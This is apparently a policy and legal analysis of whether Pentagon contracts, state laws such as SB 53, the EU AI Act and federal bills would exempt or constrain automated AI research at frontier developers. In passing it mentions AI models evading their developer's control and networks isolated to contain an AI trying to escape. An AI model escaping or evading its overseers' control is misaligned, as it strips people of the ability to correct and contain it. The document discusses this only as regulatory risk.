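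These purchasing preferences are weaker support than they first seem. Other-transaction agreements exist partly to pay for new technology, and spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to government auditors' figures in Toh and Ayoub's report. US law also lets the Pentagon classify equipment developed mainly for the military as "commercial", as long as it is "of a type" that the public or businesses use. Research agents would probably pass that test easily, since AI companies already use them.

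Supporters of this answer can also point out that OpenAI's first Pentagon award, even at its maximum value, was small compared with the company's revenue, and that a researcher who moves to a classified network stops improving the products that bring in most of that revenue.

Reputation might also hold companies back. Amodei claims that responsible practices spread through competition for staff. By this account, when recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice and told the companies they had turned down, those companies almost always became more interested in it. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If so, a developer that used a military contract to get around a safety rule would lose recruits and sales. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and the penalty works only if people find out.

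But if return flow is possible, the same dependence on commercial customers could make a contract more attractive, because those customers want the best model available and the Pentagon's fee would then hardly matter.

### The state should be free to commission the research

Someone can believe that defense contracts would undo a civilian limit and also want them to. People who hold this view usually argue first that other countries will automate AI research whether or not the United States restrains its own companies, and that a government that stays out will fall behind. They add that a government has to understand a technology that others may use against it.

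US officials have often stated the premise about rivals. The Pentagon's January memo ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and referred to "the AI arms race." Singh objects that the memo treats the race as a settled fact, when nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president had also directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

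Amodei accepts much of this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and in the November essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Yet he proposes slowing research at American companies, keeping export controls and seeking coordination with China. A person can therefore take the rivalry seriously without wanting an exemption for the Pentagon's research.

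Chan and colleagues explain why a small lead could matter so much. After full automation, the speed of progress would depend largely on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. As AI improves, the effective research workforce grows, but new discoveries also get harder to make, and *r* reflects both effects. Progress gradually fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

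If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a rival with a six-month lead would be ahead by about five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues write that this acceleration could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

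The estimates are very uncertain, and the calculation begins only after full automation, which no developer has reached. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow progress. By the same reasoning, rivals have a motive to strike or threaten first, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want countries to negotiate limits and ways to verify them. If a verified agreement held, the main argument for exempting military research would be much weaker.

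The case from understanding has more to do with defense. Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The agency kept access to the model despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The interest was not purely defensive, since current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks.

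*America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, turns this into a policy proposal. Selected federal teams would receive new frontier models before or around their release, so they can fix weaknesses before adversaries exploit them. Some of the work could run on classified networks or other government-controlled computers.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary version with up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The foundation called the order a step forward but too small, and warned against responding to advances in cyberattacks with a strict licensing regime for AI.

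All of this concerns access to models that companies have already built. The case for commissioned research also depends on the claim that a finished model gives a poor idea of how quickly automated research could produce the next one. The government might need to run some of that research itself to know what a rival could do. This is a reasonable argument for small, carefully measured experiments, but a weaker one for training the strongest successor model possible, because a government can learn a good deal about the process without finishing it.

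A third answer is that the state is a safer place for the work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act, the US law that governs nuclear information, as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. The aim would be to keep dangerous findings from rogue actors. If some research needs that much protection, it would be natural to assign it to a cleared team on a government-approved network.

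Chan and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this argument. They suggest that regulators might require some automated research systems to run on networks with no outside connection, which would make theft harder and help contain an AI system that tried to escape. A classified network already offers much of that isolation. But Chan and colleagues also ask for slower research and access for independent evaluators, which isolation does not provide. Someone who borrows only the isolated network is adopting only the part of their plan that suits a military customer.

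In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, endorsed the most ambitious form of this position when it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that such a project plan its automated research to improve safety as well as capabilities. None of these officials and writers was specifically defending research that a civilian limit had forbidden to everyone else. Their arguments lend some support to allowing it, but a supporter would still have to explain why the government needs its own exception and can't change the rule for everyone.

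### Where the answers part

The disagreement begins with what the laws exempt. Defense contracts are a serious way around a limit only if an exemption covers a developer's research and training, not just the military's use of a finished system. People who want the state to commission research also need such an exemption, or a separate legal power that overrides the limit.

People also disagree about what the contracts buy, especially whether a loosely worded agreement could cover training a successor even if the officials who signed it intended something ordinary.

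A company can also stretch an exemption further when outsiders can't check its work. People who expect companies to do little restricted research under contract are relying on evaluators, regulators or members of Congress to notice it. Supporters of state-commissioned research need less public disclosure, but their safety case is weak if nobody independent can inspect the project.

Another dispute is over who decides whether to do the research. A developer might refuse, and the government might try to insist. Or a developer might want to do it when the Pentagon isn't interested. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about how the military could use existing models, so it doesn't settle who would prevail in a dispute over training new ones.

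Finally, people draw different lessons from history. Companies and laboratories did regulated work for the armed forces in nuclear technology and other fields long before AI. If civilian rules usually covered that work, either from the start or after a few years, a loophole for AI research would be less likely to last.

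## Which AI laws give way to defense work

California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act require disclosure and risk management, but neither makes a developer delay or stop automated AI research. For now, a defense contract could therefore relieve a developer only of duties like disclosure and risk management. The laws' exceptions still matter because legislators reuse each other's wording, so the same exceptions could be copied into stricter laws. A bill that reached the US House in July 2026 repeats one of California's exceptions almost word for word.

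### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the act's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

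A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the maximum value of each Pentagon award of July 2025.

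None of this forbids research or imposes a waiting period. In the hypothetical case, the developer could start building research agents with its newest model on March 2 even without a contract. The contract would affect only what the developer had to assess and report.

SB 53 could enforce a delay indirectly. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, so a company that wrote a waiting period into its framework would have to honor it. But the company could also rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer with a Pentagon contract could therefore drop the waiting period before publishing its justification.

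The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Section 22757.11 excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government."

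That phrase most naturally covers what the government itself does, such as an Army unit using a model to plan an operation. When a developer's own engineers train a model in the company's data center, the activity is the company's, even if the Pentagon pays for it. A developer could argue that contract work is also the government's activity, and the act doesn't define the phrase. But the act also says it should be construed liberally to serve its purposes, which favors reading its exceptions narrowly. The developer's argument would be stronger in the classified-network version of the invented case, particularly if government employees ran the agents.

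Where the exclusion does apply, the developer wouldn't have to assess the excluded risk, reduce it or include it in the quarterly summary, because most of the act's duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It would still have to report some accidents, because the act defines those separately. If the developer lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt, it would have 15 days to tell the state, whoever was paying for the work.

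Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. The act doesn't define "strictly", but the ordinary meaning is that the developer can't obey both the act and the contract. Extra cost or a general expectation of discretion would not be enough. A contract that doesn't mention disclosure creates no conflict, however sensitive the parties consider the work, because the developer can report to the state without breaking any term.

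Suppose instead the contract forbids the developer from telling anyone outside the Defense Department about the research agents. The developer can't describe them in its quarterly summary, so the act gives way on that point. It still has to report on its other internal uses. It must also follow its framework while building the agents, because a ban on discussing the work doesn't prevent the developer from assessing the risks. If the contract allows disclosure with an official's consent, the developer would probably have to ask for that consent before claiming a conflict.

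This exception is a problem because the two parties write the contract's terms. Under Section 5(d), a secrecy term need not protect classified information or serve any particular purpose, and the contract need not predate the duty. A developer and a willing contracting officer could therefore create the conflict by agreeing on a broad confidentiality clause.

Section 5(d) covers only a contract with "a frontier developer," which the act defines as the person who trained the model. The act counts affiliates when it measures revenue, but not in this clause. If a subsidiary such as OpenAI Public Sector, which signed OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement, has not trained a model, its contract may not qualify. A subcontract under a company such as Palantir probably would not either. A court might treat a corporate group as one developer, but that would go beyond the literal text.

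SB 53 will avoid many conflicts by letting developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. Section 5(d) is hardly needed for classified information, because federal law already restricts who may receive it and a separate clause of the act gives federal law precedence.

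### Government models and New York's version

A developer would also find it hard to defend a framework that exempted its government models, because SB 53 requires the framework to apply to the developer's frontier models and has no separate category for those built for government customers. The developer could lawfully leave out risks from the government's own use, which are not catastrophic risks under the act, but it would still have to address the risk that a government model escaped control during training at the company. Anthropic has said that its Claude Gov models went through the same safety tests as its other models, which suggests that it was not relying on an exemption when it released them.

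New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely. An exception to one state's act still doesn't excuse a developer's breach of the other's. AGORA's text of California's SB 53 also makes that act's duties cumulative with those under other laws.

If New York's amended act contains both of California's clauses, the analysis is much the same. If it has the federal-activity exclusion but not the contract clause, a confidentiality term that excused a developer from reporting to California would not excuse it from reporting to New York. The developer would then have to rely on federal law, which is harder than relying on a contract it helped write.

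### Models below the computing threshold

A developer may not need a defense exception if SB 53 doesn't cover its model. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if it has ever trained one model above the compute threshold. But the framework and quarterly summaries concern "frontier models," so those duties would not extend to a newer model below the threshold. The act encourages but doesn't require developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold. Its whistleblower protections do cover dangers from a frontier developer's less compute-intensive models.

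SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 to adapt the model for the Pentagon, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, and the contract work has brought the model under SB 53. The same fine-tuning would not count if the Pentagon did it, because the act counts only changes that the developer makes.

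If Kaplan's figures leave out some of this later training, a few of the Claude models could be above the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold excludes more of Anthropic's recent work from SB 53 than the defense exceptions do under any plausible reading. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but it can't change the definition.

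### The EU's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act has a broader defense exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the act does not apply to AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion covers both governments and private companies.

The draft that ECNL criticized also excluded systems developed exclusively for those purposes. In the final text, "exclusively" describes how someone supplies or uses a system, which is easier to check than why someone built it. Under Recital 24, one of the introductory notes that guide interpretation, the act covers systems supplied for both military and civilian purposes. It also covers a military system when someone uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement, even temporarily.

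The military exclusion refers to AI systems but not AI models. In the act, a model is the trained network and a system is a product built around it. The rules for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter. The research exemptions in Article 2 refer to both systems and models, which suggests that leaving models out of the military exclusion has a legal effect. On that reading, a general-purpose model on sale in Europe must follow the model rules even if armed forces also use it.

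A developer could reply that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' authority over their own national security. This might protect a model built for the French or Polish defense ministry, but it would do little for a company working for the Pentagon, because the United States is not a member state.

For automated AI research, the research exemptions probably matter more than the defense exemption. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one can therefore rely on these exemptions without a military customer.

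Once a developer offers a general-purpose model in the EU, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those that come from its development. A Claude model could easily be above the EU threshold and below California's. But a successor that stays on a Pentagon network is not on the European market, so the model rules would not apply to it, even without the military exclusion.

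### Amodei's waiting period

Proposals for federal law go further than the state and European rules. Parekh (2026) lists the five principles of Amodei's November outline in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A developer would have to host evaluators, observe the waiting period for significantly more capable models, and assess risks when it starts training a model or using it internally. Inspectors from government or licensed firms could block internal training as well as releases, and capability thresholds would block models whose safety had not kept up.

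Parekh's list does not specify whether military work would be covered or exempt. Because the list is only an outline, Congress would have to decide this when drafting a bill. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a state could in principle pass a stricter rule with a narrower exemption.

The wording of the waiting period may matter as much as any exemption. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, quoted by Häggström, the company won't apply a new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days. The Straits Times similarly describes the proposed legal waiting period as one when a frontier model cannot be used to improve the capabilities of future ones.

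Building research agents for the Pentagon arguably does not itself improve a future model. The agents are software around an existing model, and they improve a future one only when someone runs them on a training project. A developer could therefore spend the whole waiting period building and testing agents, then use them to work on the successor the day the period ended. To prevent this, the law would have to cover tools for AI research as well as the research itself.

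Parekh notes that Anthropic's version allows the new model to be used immediately for safety and security work. Here "security" mostly means protecting the company's models and computers. If a legislator copied the word into a statute without defining it, contractors would have a good chance of successfully arguing that it included national security.

In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a longer proposal that called for frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish what they found and answer to an agency that could act on the results. According to Quartz (2026), one of the four risks was AI-accelerated AI development. The rules would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The computing threshold would cover many more models than SB 53's, and naming automated research as a risk would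 make it harder for developers to leave it out of their assessments.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had earlier released a much broader draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems.

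The bill takes its definition of catastrophic risk largely from SB 53, including the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. A developer could therefore argue, as it could in California, that its contract research is federal activity. But the bill has no clause that yields to federal contracts, so a confidentiality term in a contract would not excuse the developer from complying.

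The concession for national security is narrower. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for national security reasons can delay publishing its report on that model until it supplies the model to someone else without such obligations. It must send the report to the Commerce Department no later than the day it supplies the model. The public may wait indefinitely for the report, but a civilian agency has it from the start. This is a better compromise than California's because the developer can't widen the concession by changing its contract.

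Reports on internal use would go to Commerce every three months. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, whose work would cover internal use. A verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, though the bill does not grant anyone a security clearance. If a developer limited the verifier's access to a classified project, the verifier would have to describe the limitation in its report.

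The verifiers' standard could favor defense work even without an exemption. It requires developers to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could count military advantage as a benefit, and that claim would be very hard for a verifier without a security clearance to dispute.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, though it does not impose a routine delay. A suspension order could cover development and internal use. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day order, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

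Under the FRONTIER Act, a Pentagon contract would not automatically protect a developer from a suspension order. However, the secretary of commerce may limit a suspension to particular people or purposes, and so could halt a model's use in commercial research while allowing a military project to continue. An exemption for defense work would probably arise this way, because the secretaries of commerce and defense serve the same president.

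Like SB 53, the bill does not cover models that need less computing power than its threshold. The threshold is printed as "10✖26" operations, which is evidently meant to be 10^26. Commerce could raise this number by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to act again to cover the models that Kaplan described.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. This could displace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though California could argue that its existing duties survive because the bill only bars "new" ones. A mandatory waiting period doesn't clearly belong to any of these areas, so a state might still be able to enact one.

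### Bills that send information to the military

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, would regulate defense contracts rather than exempt them. It would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its agreements with suppliers of frontier AI models. The requirement covers contracts, task orders and any "other agreement" to develop, train or provide AI for the department, so it would include prototype agreements. The Pentagon would have 90 days to add the clause to existing agreements.

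Under this clause, a contractor would have to report worrying behavior by its models to the Pentagon within seven days. The behavior to be reported includes "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems." The duty applies to any model the contractor develops or trains, so it could cover the company's commercial research as well as its military work. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees of Congress within a week of receiving a report.

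The bill requires a contractor to report the behavior only if it has not already disclosed it to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon ordered the research agents, the developer would have little to report. The clause would be more useful if the agents later began to improve the company's next commercial model, because the company would have to tell the Pentagon if it had not already done so. The bill doesn't forbid such research, and the information goes to the Pentagon as the customer rather than to a civilian regulator.

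Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would also give information to a defense agency. According to King & Spalding, it would require developers to give the NSA access to frontier models at least 21 days in advance. Introducing a model into interstate or foreign commerce would trigger the requirement, and the access would include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Fines would start at $100,000 a day while the model remains available. A model used only for its developer's own research has arguably not entered commerce, so the bill may not cover the research that worries Amodei.

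Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that a later bill, the American AI Security Act, was introduced on September 18, and describes its requirements as mandatory, unlike the voluntary arrangements in the president's June order. Like the other bills, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

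### What federal contractors can claim against state law

A developer whose contract does not trigger an exception might still argue that the Constitution protects it. Under a rule called intergovernmental immunity, states can't regulate the federal government directly. They also can't discriminate against the government or the companies that deal with it, unless Congress clearly allows this.

In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a Washington State law discriminated against the federal government and its contractors. The law made it easier for certain workers at Hanford, a site where the government once produced plutonium for nuclear weapons, to win compensation for illness. It covered people who worked there for federal contractors but not comparable workers elsewhere.

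This case does not help a developer much against SB 53, because SB 53 applies to every large frontier developer, with or without federal contracts. A state that wrote a special rule for Pentagon-funded AI research would have a serious legal problem, but a general 90-day wait would not discriminate against that research.

Contractors have a better argument when a state law would prevent the government from carrying out one of its own functions. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that California probably could not apply its ban on private detention centers to a company that held immigrants for the federal government, because the state would in effect be overriding a federal agency's decision about how to do its work. The Pentagon could raise a similar objection to a state ban on automated AI research. Contractors would have a weaker argument against a 90-day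 delay, and a still weaker one against a duty to file a confidential summary, because neither stops the government from getting the work done.

The government contractor defense is narrower. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The hatch opened outward and could not be opened against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

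*Boyle* protects against claims for damages, but it would not excuse a developer from filing a report or observing a waiting period. If a research agent caused harm and the victims sued, the developer might still fail the first condition, that the government approved precise specifications, because a prototype agreement to explore what AI agents can do leaves most of the design to the company.

Both doctrines protect contractors only from state law. If Congress imposed a waiting period without an exemption, the Pentagon could not waive it in a contract, and a developer could not use either doctrine to avoid it.

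### The invented case under each rule

The table shows how these texts would apply to the invented case if Congress had passed the bills unchanged and the model were above each rule's computing threshold.

| Rule | Status | Could the work start on March 2? | Effect of the Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, even without the agreement | Can excuse a report that its terms forbid; risks from the government's own lawful activity do not count |
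| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes, even without the agreement | Depends on whether the amended text has California's two clauses |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, even without the agreement | Little: the research exemptions already cover most work before release |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Yes, unless the commerce secretary has suspended the work | Can postpone publication of a report, but not its delivery to Commerce |
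| S. 4656 | Senate bill | Yes | Creates a duty to report automated research to the Pentagon, unless the Pentagon already knows |
| Secure AI Act | Senate bill | Yes | None for internal research; the NSA gets access before a model enters commerce |
| Amodei's waiting period | Outline | No, if building the agents counts as improving future models | None, unless Congress adds an exemption |

Only the last rule would stop the defense work, and it has no legal text. Its drafters might borrow exceptions from the other laws.

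If Congress added California's exclusion for lawful federal activity to a 90-day wait, the project would probably still be illegal if the company's engineers ran it in the company's data center. It would probably be legal if government employees ran the agents on a classified network. If cleared company engineers did the work on a government network, it could be legal or illegal. Developers would therefore have a reason to move the work onto government systems, where civilian inspectors would find it hardest to check.

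The strict-conflict clause would have a much greater effect in a delay law than in SB 53. Under a disclosure law, the state loses part of a report. Under a delay law, the clause could remove the wait itself, depending on the delivery date the parties chose. If a contract required the developer to deliver agents built with the newest model by April 30, compliance would be impossible, so the wait would not apply. A contract for delivery by December 31 would create no conflict, since the developer could wait until May 30 and still have seven months.

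The EU's "exclusively" test would be the hardest to satisfy. If the developer also used the agents on its own commercial models, the agents would no longer serve only military purposes and would lose the exemption.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order suspending a model also covers modified versions of it and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, weights or internal workings, unless the commerce secretary decides otherwise. A waiting-period law could use similar language to exempt the Pentagon's project while keeping the models and data it produced out of commercial training until the wait was over. This would not stop an engineer from using a better training method learned on the project in commercial work.

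## What the contracts pay for and whether frontier research could fit inside them

An exemption for defense work helps a developer only if a defense contract covers the research it wants to do. None of the clauses reported so far pays a developer to train a successor model or to have AI systems do AI research. But some of the wording is loose enough to cover related work, and the government has redacted several tasks it later added to the agreements.

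### What the four companies must deliver

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon agreements through a lawsuit. They include the July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments. According to Biddle, each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting."

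Under all four agreements, the companies and the Pentagon exchange information. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and brief it on how their models perform and where they expect the technology to go. In return, they may receive briefings on military missions and threats, and datasets for testing models on defense tasks. One stated purpose of these briefings is to "inform development / release of technologies," so the Pentagon expected some of what it shared to affect the companies' decisions about their products.

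The companies must also forecast the risks of "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features" so that the Pentagon can understand them before the models or features arrive. This clause could give the Pentagon an account of a developer's automated research that no civilian regulator has, though it does not pay for training the next model.

Heidy Khlaaf told Biddle that the labs' forecasts had so far offered little evidence and had emphasized risks that serve the labs' interests, such as a supposed AI arms race. Her objection has some force here, because a developer that predicted that a rival would automate AI research would also give the Pentagon a reason to fund the same research at home.

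Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in simulated crises, called tabletop exercises, with Pentagon staff. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 also places company engineers inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations, to help government employees install and use OpenAI's system. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded from the documents that the labs' staff were far more involved in the Pentagon's AI development than people had understood. She was concerned about surveillance and targeting. The embedded engineers' reported duties do not include research on better models.

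### The wording that comes closest

The Pentagon hoped these exchanges would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models," according to language Biddle found in all four agreements. It gave intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as examples of where the refined models would help.

Refining a model ordinarily means changing one that already exists, for example by fine-tuning it. It would be hard to call a new training run from scratch refinement, but the word fits quite well when developers produce a stronger version by training an existing model further. The contract describes refinement as a benefit that the Pentagon expected from working with the companies, not as a task that a company must complete.

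The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an early February version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. It required a task headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models," meaning models designed for national security uses. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this version was a draft, and they deny agreeing to its definition of those models, which called for "minimal refusal rates." The agreement OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

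The heading suggests adapted models like Anthropic's Claude Gov, since a contract for a successor model would more naturally mention developing or training one. But the heading doesn't indicate how much work is involved, and the hidden text could require anything from a few weeks of testing to a large training project.

The Pentagon added tasks to the agreements as the work progressed, and the government redacted their descriptions too, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Developers usually treat their training methods as trade secrets, so the government would probably cite corporate confidentiality to redact a clause about frontier research, but it would also redact many routine clauses for that reason. When Biddle wrote, the government had not yet released the agreements that put Google's and xAI's models on classified networks. The evidence that the Pentagon was not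 buying frontier research is therefore much stronger for 2025 than for 2026.

In the invented case, the developer might not need a new agreement. The July 2025 awards were for "agentic AI workflows," and an official could plausibly ask for research agents to tune the military's own models. Training a successor would fit that description less easily, so the parties would probably have to add a task. They have done this by amendment before, and outsiders may see only a heading when they do.

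### Training on secret data

The Pentagon has also discussed having AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, models on its classified networks could use secret documents to produce answers but could not be trained on them, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Using a document to produce an answer leaves a model's weights unchanged, but training changes them, so the information becomes part of the model.

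A copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data inside a data center that the government has approved for classified projects, according to an excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Pentagon would still own the data. Company employees with the right clearance might see it, but only in rare cases.

This is closer to frontier research than anything in the reported text of the four agreements, because the government would need computers for training models as well as running them, and people who know how to train them. But the company would still be adapting a finished model. Giving it knowledge of, for example, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would do little to improve its general reasoning.

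Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed to a risk within the department if people with different levels of access share one model. The obvious remedy is to train a separate model for each group. This would require many similar training jobs, which are good candidates for automation.

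A broadly worded civilian limit could classify the work of the agents that ran those jobs as restricted research, even if nobody wanted a more capable model. Legislators would then have a sensible reason to exempt the work. But if they exempted all military training of AI models, they would also exempt training a successor model.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the government program whose published aims come closest to automated AI research. The department funds much of the country's physical science and also maintains its nuclear weapons. *Genesis Mission datasets* quotes Trump's order, which calls for training "scientific foundation models" (large models for scientific work) on federal data and for AI agents that "automate research workflows."

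Shortly afterward, the department announced $320 million in awards. They included $30 million for a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory that plans to build "self-improving AI models" for several fields of science and engineering, according to the American Institute of Physics.

The phrase seems to mean something narrower than automated AI research. Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, told GovCIO Media that the mission's shared computing platform could run "closed, self-reinforcing loops." For example, a model might suggest a new alloy, an automated laboratory might make and test it, and the results would train the next version of the model to predict alloys better. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) similarly describe "scientific self-improving feedback" that would speed up research on energy, basic science and national security.

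In automated AI research, the experiments are on AI itself, so a success can improve the system that runs the next experiment, while discovering a better alloy doesn't. But much of the software for planning experiments, running them and interpreting results would be the same as in materials research, and a team could redirect it to machine learning without starting again.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners and mentions a separate request for ideas on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security." OpenAI says its part is to connect its models with the laboratories' researchers, supercomputers and simulations, which mostly means using existing models.

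The Genesis Mission will probably pay for some new models as well. IFP, a think tank, notes that the mission's goals include faster reactor development and better planning of the power grid, and that the department's descriptions rule out relying only on off-the-shelf language models. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the money would come from more than 15 agencies. The total is at least 25 times the ceiling on a single Pentagon award, though the agencies will divide it among many fields.

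A ban on "self-improving AI" could easily cover the Argonne consortium by accident, because the consortium's sponsors describe its work in nearly the same words. Congress would want to protect a program of this size. An exemption for federally sponsored science might then be as useful to a developer as one for defense, and it would be easier to justify to the public.

### How the sums compare with a developer's budget

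Each of the four Pentagon agreements has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spends the full amount. It has committed far less. Contract records republished by HigherGov list the potential value of Anthropic's award as $1,999,998, the same amount the Pentagon initially committed to OpenAI.

Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest public federal payment was $3.5 million from the military's cyberwarfare command for "AI platform training," which appears to mean teaching people to use AI. Poulson also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's projected annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026.

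Based on the March figure, $100 million a year is about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly two days' worth. The $2 million of its actual award is less than an hour's revenue. If revenue has grown since March, both amounts are now an even smaller share.

The FRONTIER Act gives a rough idea of what the largest developers spend on research. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or an average of at least $3.3 billion a year. The Pentagon's $100 million would be 3% of that minimum yearly average.

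The ceiling looks larger when compared with the cost of computing. Suppose a developer rents chips at $2.50 an hour and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is realistic for the chips that many companies bought in 2023 and 2024. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $174 million. The full ceiling could pay for one such run, while the $2 million committed would pay for about 1% of one. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less computing than that threshold.

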